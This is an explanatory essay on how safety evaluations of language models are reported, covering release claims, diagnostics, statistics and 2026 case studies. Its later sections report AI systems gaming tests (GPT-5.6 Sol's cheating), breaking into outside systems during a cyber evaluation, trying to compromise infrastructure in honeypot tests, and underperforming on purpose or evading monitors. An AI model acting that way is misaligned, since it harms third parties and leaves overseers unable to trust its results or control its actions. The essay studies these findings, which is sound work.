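# Reporting safety evaluations of language models: release claims, diagnostics and operational metrics

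## What do a release claim, a diagnostic and an operational metric each tell the reader?

A safety evaluation of a large language model is a structured test of how the model responds to prompts in situations where its output could do harm. Evaluators may want to know whether it will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, whether a user can get that explanation by disguising the request, or whether the model refuses harmless questions because they contain an alarming word. Developers run these tests while building a model and again before releasing it, and government institutes and outside firms run their own. Customers, regulators and researchers use the published results to decide how far they can rely on the model.

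A release claim states that the model met its developer's conditions for release. A diagnostic describes a single behaviour, to help find or explain a fault. An operational metric describes how the system runs, such as how fast it answers and how much each answer costs. Confusing the three leads to bad inferences. A model can decline nearly every request on one list of harmful prompts and still be unfit for release, and faster answers are not evidence that a model is safer.

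### The parts of an evaluation

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides the design of an evaluation into deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. Deciding what to measure is difficult because evaluators cannot test the harm itself. To assess the risk of biological weapons, for example, an evaluator measures a proxy, such as the model's accuracy on biology questions or the planning time it saves a volunteer. Each proxy covers only part of the risk.

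A safety evaluation starts with a set of prompts or tasks. A refusal test may combine harmful requests, which the model should decline, with harmless ones that resemble them. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal.

The prompts go to a configuration, which is everything that defines the tested system: the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), their precision, the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message), safeguards such as filters, the serving software, and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. A model's name specifies very little of this. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a diagnostic study of 11 models, ran each model from its released weights with no system prompt or moderation filter, and with the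 temperature (the main setting for randomness) at 0.7. The aim was to attribute any refusal to the model's own training. The setup makes sense for that purpose, but the results do not describe a product that includes a filter.

xAI ran every evaluation in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final release checkpoint", a saved state of the weights from shortly before the end of development. To apply the results to the released model, a reader has to assume that the last changes did not affect safety.

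The same model weights can behave differently on different servers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns of this in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Software bugs, an incorrectly set chat template or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) can degrade a model in ways that don't show in an average score. Outputs also vary even at temperature zero, because the provider processes requests in batches. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record the provider, the known serving details and whether safeguards were on. Its guidance mainly concerns capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but the same variables can also affect a refusal rate.

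Next, a judge labels each output safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and model judges are attractive because they can read thousands of answers cheaply. Their accuracy is a separate empirical question. Raw agreement with reference labels can flatter a judge: if 95% of outputs are safe, a judge that always answers "safe" agrees 95% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa,

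$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), chance-corrected agreement for a model judge ran from 0.14 on safety risk to 0.79 on whether the model had refused. The judging was decent at recognising refusals and close to useless at rating danger, so a report that gave one overall agreement figure would have hidden the weak half.

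### Scores, baselines, thresholds and intervals

Suppose a model declines 392 of 400 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 98%. A reader needs a point of comparison to interpret that rate.

An evaluator can compare a result with a baseline or a threshold. A baseline is the configuration against which the evaluator measures a change, such as last year's model or the same model before quantization. A threshold is a value that the result has to reach. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions, since a model may improve on a poor baseline and still miss the threshold, or do slightly worse than an excellent baseline and still meet the threshold easily.

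Either comparison also needs an allowance for chance, because another 400 prompts of the same sort would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. The textbook formula for a proportion gives

$$0.98 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{400}} = 0.98 \pm 0.014,$$

or 96.6% to 99.4%. That formula works badly near 0% and 100%, which is where refusal rates tend to sit. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives 96.1% to 99.0%.

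With a threshold of 97%, the model passes if the rule uses the observed rate and fails on the same 400 answers if the rule requires the lower end of the interval to reach 97%. Neither rule is wrong, but a team that hasn't chosen one beforehand can pick whichever gives the result it wants.

The right interval also depends on which kind of accuracy it is meant to cover. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The interval above suits generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only chance variation comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs.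 A safety reader usually cares about generalized accuracy, since real users will not confine themselves to the 400 prompts. But the wider population includes only similar questions, so the interval does not apply to a style of attack that is missing from the test set.

Researchers often leave out intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

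### The three kinds of result

A release claim is a statement that a named system met stated conditions for a stated kind of release. For an imaginary Model M, it might read: "Model M 1.2, at 8-bit precision with system prompt 7 and the input filter on, met all five conditions that we set on 3 March for release through our public API." The claim is based on a release gate, a rule fixed before testing that turns results into a decision to release, hold or reject. The reader learns from the claim what the gate's result was for one configuration. How much reassurance the claim gives depends on the five conditions, and a true claim can give very little if they were weak.

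A diagnostic tests one behaviour, component or mechanism to find or explain problems, and is not sufficient for release. An example of a diagnostic result is "With no system prompt and no filter, Model M 1.2 declined 392 of 400 harmful chemistry requests (98%; 95% interval 96.1% to 99.0%)." This is more precise than the release claim but much narrower. It does not cover biology, long conversations or the filtered product that customers will use.

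Some diagnostics are screening tests, which take little effort to run and are used to decide which systems need fuller testing. Screening can also be used within a single test to decide which outputs people should review first. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, an automatic pass sorted outputs by priority for review, and all seven outputs that broke the policy landed in the high-priority group. This is encouraging, but seven cases are too few to establish how many violations the pass would miss on a larger set.

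An operational metric measures how a system runs, such as its latency (the wait for an answer), throughput or cost. For example, a report might state, "On the same hardware, with 20 requests at a time, Model M 1.2's median response time fell from 1.9 seconds at 16-bit precision to 1.3 seconds at 8-bit." This sentence reports an operational delta, the change in an operational metric against a named baseline under matched conditions. The result is useful to whoever pays for the servers, but it doesn't show whether the answers became better, worse or dangerous.

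These names are a convention, and organisations also classify evaluations in other ways. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a Gemini model had gone through "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations" before release, which roughly correspond to diagnostics and gate evidence. Ulurmak and Kurban want capability, behavioural robustness and governance disclosure kept as separate layers of evidence and not combined into a single safety score. Their layers don't match the three kinds here, since a behavioural robustness test might be a diagnostic at one company and part of a gate at another.

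### The same number in different uses

A refusal rate of 98% can be a diagnostic or evidence for a release gate, depending on how the team uses it. A team that is still training Model M may run the 400 prompts every week to see whether the latest change helped, and the refusal rate is then a diagnostic. If the team has also written down that release requires at least 97% on a given prompt set, in the configuration that customers will get, then the rate from the final run under those conditions is evidence for the gate. The team has to set the threshold before that run, because it learns nothing from a pass if it chose 97% after seeing 98%.

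If developers use a prompt set every week, they will tune the model to it, deliberately or not, and the set will no longer be fit to serve as a release gate. For evaluators who adjust their own prompts and settings, NAAIMES suggests as a starting point keeping two to five items for exploration, using 70 to 80% for tuning, and holding back the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result. The network calls failure to separate tuning data from final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work, and a release gate needs at least as careful a separation.

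Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains both diagnostics and a release claim. A table of automated tests from the development phase gives changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, including −10.4% for text safety and +0.2% for multilingual safety. The table gives no uncertainty intervals or prompt counts, so a reader cannot tell whether the multilingual figure reflects a real change. On a set of 400 prompts, for example, 0.2 points would be less than one prompt. Google DeepMind states that it expects these automated results to vary, and that staff read the flagged outputs and found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The table makes sense as a set of diagnostics. The card also makes a release claim about child safety, reporting that the model satisfied "required launch thresholds" written by expert teams, but it does not disclose those thresholds.

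In the same card's cybersecurity entry, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set and none of 13 from start to finish in a newer one. It met the "alert threshold", but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical capability level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines this as a level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

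Latency changes role in the same way. If a company refuses to ship an assistant that takes longer than two seconds to respond, response time becomes a launch condition. Meeting it shows that the assistant is fast enough to sell but adds no evidence to the safety case.

### Precedents in online experiments and clinical trials

Software companies faced this problem earlier in online experiments, in which they show a new feature to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) explains that Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to ship. Data quality metrics show whether the experiment ran properly. The overall evaluation criteria measure whether the feature succeeded. Guardrail metrics, such as page load time, must not get much worse. Diagnostic metrics help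 to explain why the overall result moved. In one experiment on the MSN homepage, load time rose by 8.32% after a change that only made links open in a new tab. A breakdown showed that users no longer returned with the back button, so the average no longer included quick reloads from the browser's memory. A team that looked only at load time could have blocked a harmless feature. Spotify's scheme, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), also allows one measurement to have two roles. Minutes of music played can be both a success metric, where the team hopes for a rise, and a deterioration metric, where it tests for a fall.

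Clinical trial investigators name a primary outcome, on which the main conclusion will rest, and a list of secondary outcomes before they see the data. This stops them from promoting whichever result looks best. NAAIMES recommends a similar practice for AI, called preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start setting up the model for testing. Such a plan should also set out how to weigh many results against one another at a gate and how large a change from the baseline to tolerate.

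### Model cards, system cards and evaluation reports

Release claims, diagnostics and operational metrics appear in documents with confusingly similar titles. The AI Research Center's newsletter essay *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) distinguishes these documents by what each describes. A model card describes a model's version, intended uses, test results and known limitations. A system card describes an assembled product, which may contain several models along with filters, tools and instructions. An evaluation report describes one inquiry, including the question, the object tested, the method, the result and its uncertainty.

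The distinction matters when a developer changes one layer and leaves the others alone. Adding web browsing to a chatbot can alter its risks even though the model card remains accurate. The essay's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, a system in which a router sent each request to a faster model or a reasoning model, with smaller variants as a fallback. The system card's main evaluations covered particular models within that system, and their results do not automatically apply to the whole. Official evaluation reports can evaluate the product instead. In a report on its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) defines what it tests as an "application", a system based on generative AI that NIST accesses through an API.

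Developers use document titles loosely, however. Anthropic's system cards cover capabilities, safety evaluations and the decision to deploy, while other organisations use "system card" for a description of an application's architecture. Google DeepMind combines development diagnostics, launch thresholds and capability verdicts in a model card. To tell what kind of result a number is, a reader has to check the configuration that produced it and any rule the developer set for it before the test.

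## What turns an evaluation result into a release claim?

The release claim for the imaginary Model M named a configuration and a kind of release. It did not name the risk that the five conditions addressed, or the people who judged that the model had met them. A fuller claim, for one risk, might read:

> On 14 May our release board approved Model M 1.2, at 8-bit precision with system prompt 7 and the input filter on, for release through our public API. The decision concerns help with chemical weapons. On 3 March we set the criterion that the filtered system should answer no more than 3% of harmful chemistry requests, including disguised ones. It answered 6 of 600 (1.0%; 95% interval 0.5% to 2.2%). We tested only in English, and we do not know how the filter performs in conversations longer than 20 turns. We make no claim about the model without the filter, about fine-tuned versions or about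 other risks.

Only one sentence here reports an evaluation result. The rest gives the exact configuration, the kind of release, the risk, the criterion and its date, the decision maker, the remaining uncertainty and what the developer does not claim.

### The parts of a release claim

The configuration can include more than one model, as it did with GPT-5. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Claude Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A claim about the product's cyber risk therefore has to cover both models and the rerouting, including how often a disguised request still reaches Opus 5.5.

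The kind of release matters because it affects how much control the developer keeps. A company can add a filter to an API after launch, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. Evidence that justifies a limited preview may not justify a public launch. Even internal use can count as a release, since a capable model can do damage from inside the company that built it.

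A release claim should name a specific risk rather than say only that a model is safe, because a developer can reach different conclusions about different harms. Anthropic, for example, makes separate judgements about chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and cyberattacks.

The criterion needs a date because developers revise their criteria. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching protections to dangerous capabilities, has separate levels for known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), pointed out that version 3.3 of the policy had changed the description of the novel-weapons threat. The earlier wording was about significant help to threat actors, whereas under the new wording a model has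 to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". Mowshowitz calls this a strictly harder threshold for a model to cross, and so a weakening of the policy. He also objects that the system card presented the change as a clarification, although the policy called it a revision. He is right at least that the new threshold is harder to cross. A model could help a weapons team a great deal without replacing its scarce experts, so the same test results could put it over the old threshold and under the new one.

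Readers also need to know who made the decision and whether anyone outside the company checked it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and METR specified which version each of its two reviews covered. This matters because a reviewer's approval of one draft doesn't extend to later versions.

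Remaining uncertainty and non-claims are the easiest parts of a release claim to leave out. METR (2026) handled them well in its summary of a later evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5. It wrote that it had collected evidence about the model's ability to speed up AI research, but had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. It also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its draft. Anthropic wrote in its own document that external testing had produced findings consistent with its conclusion about AI research. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think METR had verified compliance with the threshold.

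### Two arguments for release

Developers usually justify a release in one of two ways. They can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so a malicious user would gain little even with every safeguard off. Or they can accept that the model may be dangerous and argue that the safeguards are adequate. Testing the first argument requires a model that answers as well as it can, while testing the second requires people who try to break the product with its safeguards on.

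An argument from lack of capability, if it is correct, covers more situations than an argument from safeguards, which holds only for the configuration that includes them. The argument from lack of capability still holds if someone jailbreaks the model (uses a prompt that gets around the safeguards) or steals the weights. It can fail if someone connects the model to better tools or finds a better way to prompt it.

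Both arguments can understate the risk, because evaluators who fail to draw out a dangerous capability or break a safeguard have shown only that the methods they tried did not work. A positive finding is much firmer, since one working bioweapon protocol or one successful jailbreak proves that the capability or the vulnerability exists.

### Testing before and after mitigations

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from tests run with and without mitigations, which are measures that reduce harmful output, such as refusal training and filters. The paper defines a pre-mitigation model as one that has no mitigations and refuses nothing. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so such a model may never exist during development, and the company then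 has to build a "helpful-only" version for the test. The post-mitigation model has safeguards and is the one users normally reach.

The authors combine the two tests as follows.

| | With safeguards, the model refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous capability before mitigations** | Release through an API or as open weights is probably safe | Release may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model |
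| **Tests find dangerous capability before mitigations** | API release may be safe with restrictions; the developer should not release the weights | The developer should not release the model in any form until the safeguards improve |

The table shows why a refusal rate alone cannot support a release claim. A model that declines 98% of dangerous requests belongs in the left column, but the refusal rate doesn't determine the row. A successful jailbreak gives an attacker little in the top row but could give them a great deal in the bottom row, where the company also has to protect the weights from theft and restrict fine-tuning, which can remove refusals.

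A capability test is incomplete without a refusal test. If a model is harmless because it knows too little, the capability test doesn't show whether the company's safeguards would hold on the next model, which may know more.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports, few included tests from both before and after mitigations. The models date from 2024, so the findings are dated. OpenAI did best, with detailed comparisons of its o1 model before and after mitigations. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for weapons-related capabilities. It reported whether they had crossed its thresholds, but not how often that version still refused or what the results were after mitigations. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with mitigations in place. Meta summarised its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that did not make clear which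 version it had tested. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of dangerous-capability tests either before or after mitigations.

The paper then tests the method on four commercial models. Versions without safeguards were unavailable, so it uses accuracy on about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge related to weapons, as a lower bound on capability before mitigations. The questions are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To test the safeguards, the paper uses GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and keeps the 39 that Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, identified as dangerous. An automated judge then decides whether each model complied.

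The same evaluation results can support different release claims, depending on how much capability a regulator considers too dangerous. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75% of the questions correctly, against 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three complied with 10 to 15%. If the regulator considers 60% accuracy too dangerous, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, o1 may be acceptable behind an API, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four pass on capability, although GPT-4o's safeguards remain a concern for future models.

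This works as a demonstration of the reasoning, but the paper states that it is not a definitive assessment of the models. With only 39 requests, a model that complied with 5 would have a rate of 12.8% and a 95% Wilson interval of 5.6% to 26.7%. The sample is therefore too small to rank the three models that complied least, though the gap between them and GPT-4o is too large to attribute to sample size. Multiple-choice chemistry is also a weak proxy for making a weapon, which takes laboratory skill and materials as well as knowledge.

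In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. One objection is that a company needs only one sound argument, so if it can show that its model has no dangerous capability, it shouldn't also have to test refusals. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should guide later strategy as well as support the present release. That is a good reason to run both tests, but a weaker reason to treat a release as unjustified when one argument is already convincing. For a release claim, it matters most that the company says which argument it relies on and tests the matching configuration.

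Anthropic and OpenAI now report both kinds of evidence for at least some risks. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic ran agent tests without its production safeguards, used a helpful-only variant to measure the ability to run covert influence campaigns, and separately assessed how well its cyber safeguards resist jailbreaks. OpenAI published both GPT-6 Astra's hacking results with restrictions loosened and a refusal rate under attack. Outside evaluators have also gained access, with METR receiving both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI called "railfree". The comparisons are still less neat than Bowen and colleagues wanted, because a capability score on one set of tasks and a refusal rate on another do not show how much of the measured capability an attacker could recover.

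### Claude Opus 5.5: a judgement by comparison

Two releases from September 2026 show how developers use evaluation results to make decisions. Each involves a measured result, a judgement about a threshold and a release decision, and the documents sometimes present all three in a single paragraph without separating them.

In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the measured result on chemical and biological weapons is that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests. It also had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The threshold judgement is that Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The release decision was to deploy it with the expanded biological safeguards already in use on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

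Anthropic needs more evidence to say that the model is not CB-2 than to treat it as CB-1. Treating it as CB-1 means accepting that it may be dangerous and relying on safeguards. If that assumption is wrong, the result is some unnecessary filtering. Saying that the model is not CB-2 relies on its lack of capability, and a mistake there would leave it with too little protection. Anthropic argues that the model's failures limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. This argument is based on the revised wording of the criterion and doesn't establish whether the model gives significant help to a team that already has experts.

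Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes less work than testing it directly against the criterion, and Anthropic had used this method before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. The method depends on the original judgement being right, and small differences add up. If each of five successive models is 5% more capable than the last, the fifth is 28% more capable than the starting point, though each comparison showed only a modest change. A claim based on comparison should therefore name the model at the start of the chain and say when evaluators last tested a model directly against the criterion.

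On AI research, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. It judged that the model was still far from substituting for its researchers. METR, an outside evaluator, based its assessment partly on five tasks run over 10 business days of API access, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR called its evaluation preliminary.

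Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 to single requests, mainly on illegal substances, and it did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. In the agent tests without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models that Anthropic evaluated. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) instead emphasised the model's scores on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios and on which it had the best results to date. These findings are compatible, since a model can stay within its instructions more reliably while also obeying bad instructions more often. The regressions evidently did not stop the release, and readers could better judge that choice if Anthropic marked which results could have stopped it.

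### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a limited release

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

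On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had not yet concluded that the model met either condition, but it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not comply with them. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it still referred to preliminary evidence. A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, so a developer acts as soon as its tests fail to exclude the capability, without waiting for them to establish it.

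The designation followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that test material might have leaked into the training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

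These measured results do not match the criterion word for word. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes attacks on very few. OpenAI judged from the evidence as a whole that Astra was Critical. This mismatch is easy to accept because the judgement was cautious. A company that relied on the same kind of judgement to declare a model harmless should give its readers a much longer explanation.

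A Critical designation does not by itself forbid release under OpenAI's framework. The company has to conclude that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and it did. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's post does not say what rate would have been too low. The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

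$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83.$$

This result shows that the case for release depends heavily on the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI adds to the model's own refusals. It is not an estimate of the product's failure rate, because it excludes those safeguards and real attempts are not independent.

OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack systems without being asked. In July, agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build "honeypot" tests, in which a model could try to compromise the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both ran without production safeguards, and OpenAI warned that the figures do not describe normal use. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in its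 post. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly with the default protections, and to reserve its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers at first and later for Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. The published capability results reflect Daybreak Blue access, so they show what Astra can do in the less restricted configuration. For the default configuration, readers have to rely on the safeguard evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

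Two days later, OpenAI released Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before an answer) was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. This weakens part of the case for release, because one of the safeguards in that case is a set of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI replies that the evasion occurred largely when it had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that is better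 at avoiding monitors could in principle also receive fewer flags.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three scores from one test

In both of these cases the developer had usable measurements and had to decide what they meant. METR (2026) ran into a harder problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a suite of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

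Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours according to Research & Development World, but also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

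A confidence interval accounts for chance under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule, which here changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. None of the rules is obviously correct, because cheating on a ten-hour task does not show whether the model can do it.

Any judgement about Sol's risk therefore had to draw on other evidence. Besides the "railfree" version, OpenAI had given METR the model's raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return for this access, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

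### Fixed thresholds or overall judgement?

A developer could bind itself to a numerical threshold, or it could weigh all the evidence and reach an overall judgement. Most do some of both, but people who follow the field disagree about which should determine the final decision.

The argument for fixed thresholds is mainly about incentives. By the time the results arrive, the company has spent heavily on the model and its competitors are about to release theirs. People under that pressure will find an innocent explanation for almost any result. A threshold set beforehand removes that option and lets outsiders check whether the company kept to it. Mowshowitz raised this worry about Anthropic in his review *Claude Opus 5* (2026), complaining that the tests of autonomy had become fully saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and that the company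 was now "going on vibes". A company can still change a written threshold, as Anthropic did with novel weapons, but Mowshowitz could catch that change by comparing the two texts. Outsiders wouldn't notice a similar shift in a team's private sense of acceptable risk.

Supporters of judgement over fixed thresholds can point to GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a company had promised to hold back any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, scored by METR's standard rule. Sol would have passed at 11.3 hours because its cheating lowered its score. A rule fixed in advance can only deal with the problems its authors foresaw, and frontier models keep producing new ones. Thresholds also leave out relevant evidence that doesn't come from a test. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its estimate of the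 risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change that no benchmark threshold would have required.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its judgement on misalignment as eight numbered claims, followed by limitations and an overall assessment, so critics can dispute a specific claim. The third claim is that severe misalignment that is present across contexts and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training processes and the alignment assessment. Two of the sub-claims conclude only "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The stronger overall conclusion makes sense if the four are reasonably independent. If each cuts the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of 3, four independent ones cut them by $3^4 = 81$. But if all four depend on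 the same assumption, such as that the model does not recognise tests, the combined factor could be close to 3.

Preset criteria and judgement can work together if judgement can tighten a decision but not loosen it. A company would hold back a model that failed its criterion, and it could also hold back one that passed if other evidence looked bad. OpenAI acted this way in August, when it restricted work on Astra before establishing that the model was Critical. A drawback is that a badly designed criterion will sometimes block a harmless model. The company can then revise the criterion openly, with a date and a reason, and apply the new version from the next model onwards.

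### Whether the results support the conclusions

Some critics think that companies leave out a step in the argument when they use either approach. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, especially for biological and cyber risks, where the models often scored well. He also argued that the companies were failing to bring out their models' full abilities (under-elicitation) and shared too little for outsiders to tell how badly.

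The 2026 documents partly explain how evaluation results led to release claims. OpenAI printed the Critical criterion next to the evidence for it, and Anthropic gave a specific reason why Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2. The documents explain less when the conclusion is reassuring. *Path to Astra* does not explain why a refusal rate of 91.5%, together with OpenAI's other layers, is sufficient, and readers of Anthropic's summary have to trust that the model's weaknesses would hold back a determined team.

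Developers also publish some assessments that they don't base the release decision on. For example, a company may report alarming behaviour in an alignment test but release the model because it believes the model is not yet capable of serious harm. That is a legitimate argument, and the behaviour is worth disclosing. But a reader who doesn't know which results the decision was based on will probably assume it was based on all of them.

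A more recent criticism comes from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. It argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards and risk reports present them as being, because models are probably aware of being evaluated, evaluators plausibly under-elicit them, and the models could plausibly underperform on purpose. Anthropic accepts some of this. Its August report lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. OpenAI's finding about Astra is direct evidence that a current model can underperform undetected when evaluators push it to.

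This objection applies to the claim that a model lacks a capability, because a low score could mean either that the model could not do the task or that it did not try. A developer that relies on a low score therefore needs separate evidence of effort, such as finding that the model still fails after being fine-tuned directly on similar tasks. The objection does not apply to the other argument for release, Astra's Critical designation, because a model cannot fake a working exploit by underperforming.

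## Why is a passed diagnostic not a release pass?

Suppose Model M declines all 300 harmful chemistry requests in a diagnostic, and its developer concludes that the model is fit for release. The developer is also assuming that the requests measure the harm that worries them, that chemistry is the only serious risk, that customers will receive the configuration the evaluator tested, and that 300 requests are enough to expose a failure rate that matters. If any of these assumptions is false, a model can pass the diagnostic and still be unfit for release.

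### Four ways the inference fails

A high score can reflect something other than safety. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines data for testing guards, which are models that approve or block an AI agent's actions. In one dataset, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe, so a guard that blocked every step would score 0.836 out of 1 on F1, a common accuracy measure, without telling safe steps from unsafe ones. In another dataset, a rule that looked only at the average length of an agent's commands ranked an attack above an honest run about 91% of the time. The paper does not show that real guards rely on command length, but a good score on such data is weak evidence until someone rules that out. Cheating causes a similar problem in capability tests. Staff at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, read the transcripts of its published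 capability evaluations by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the scores.

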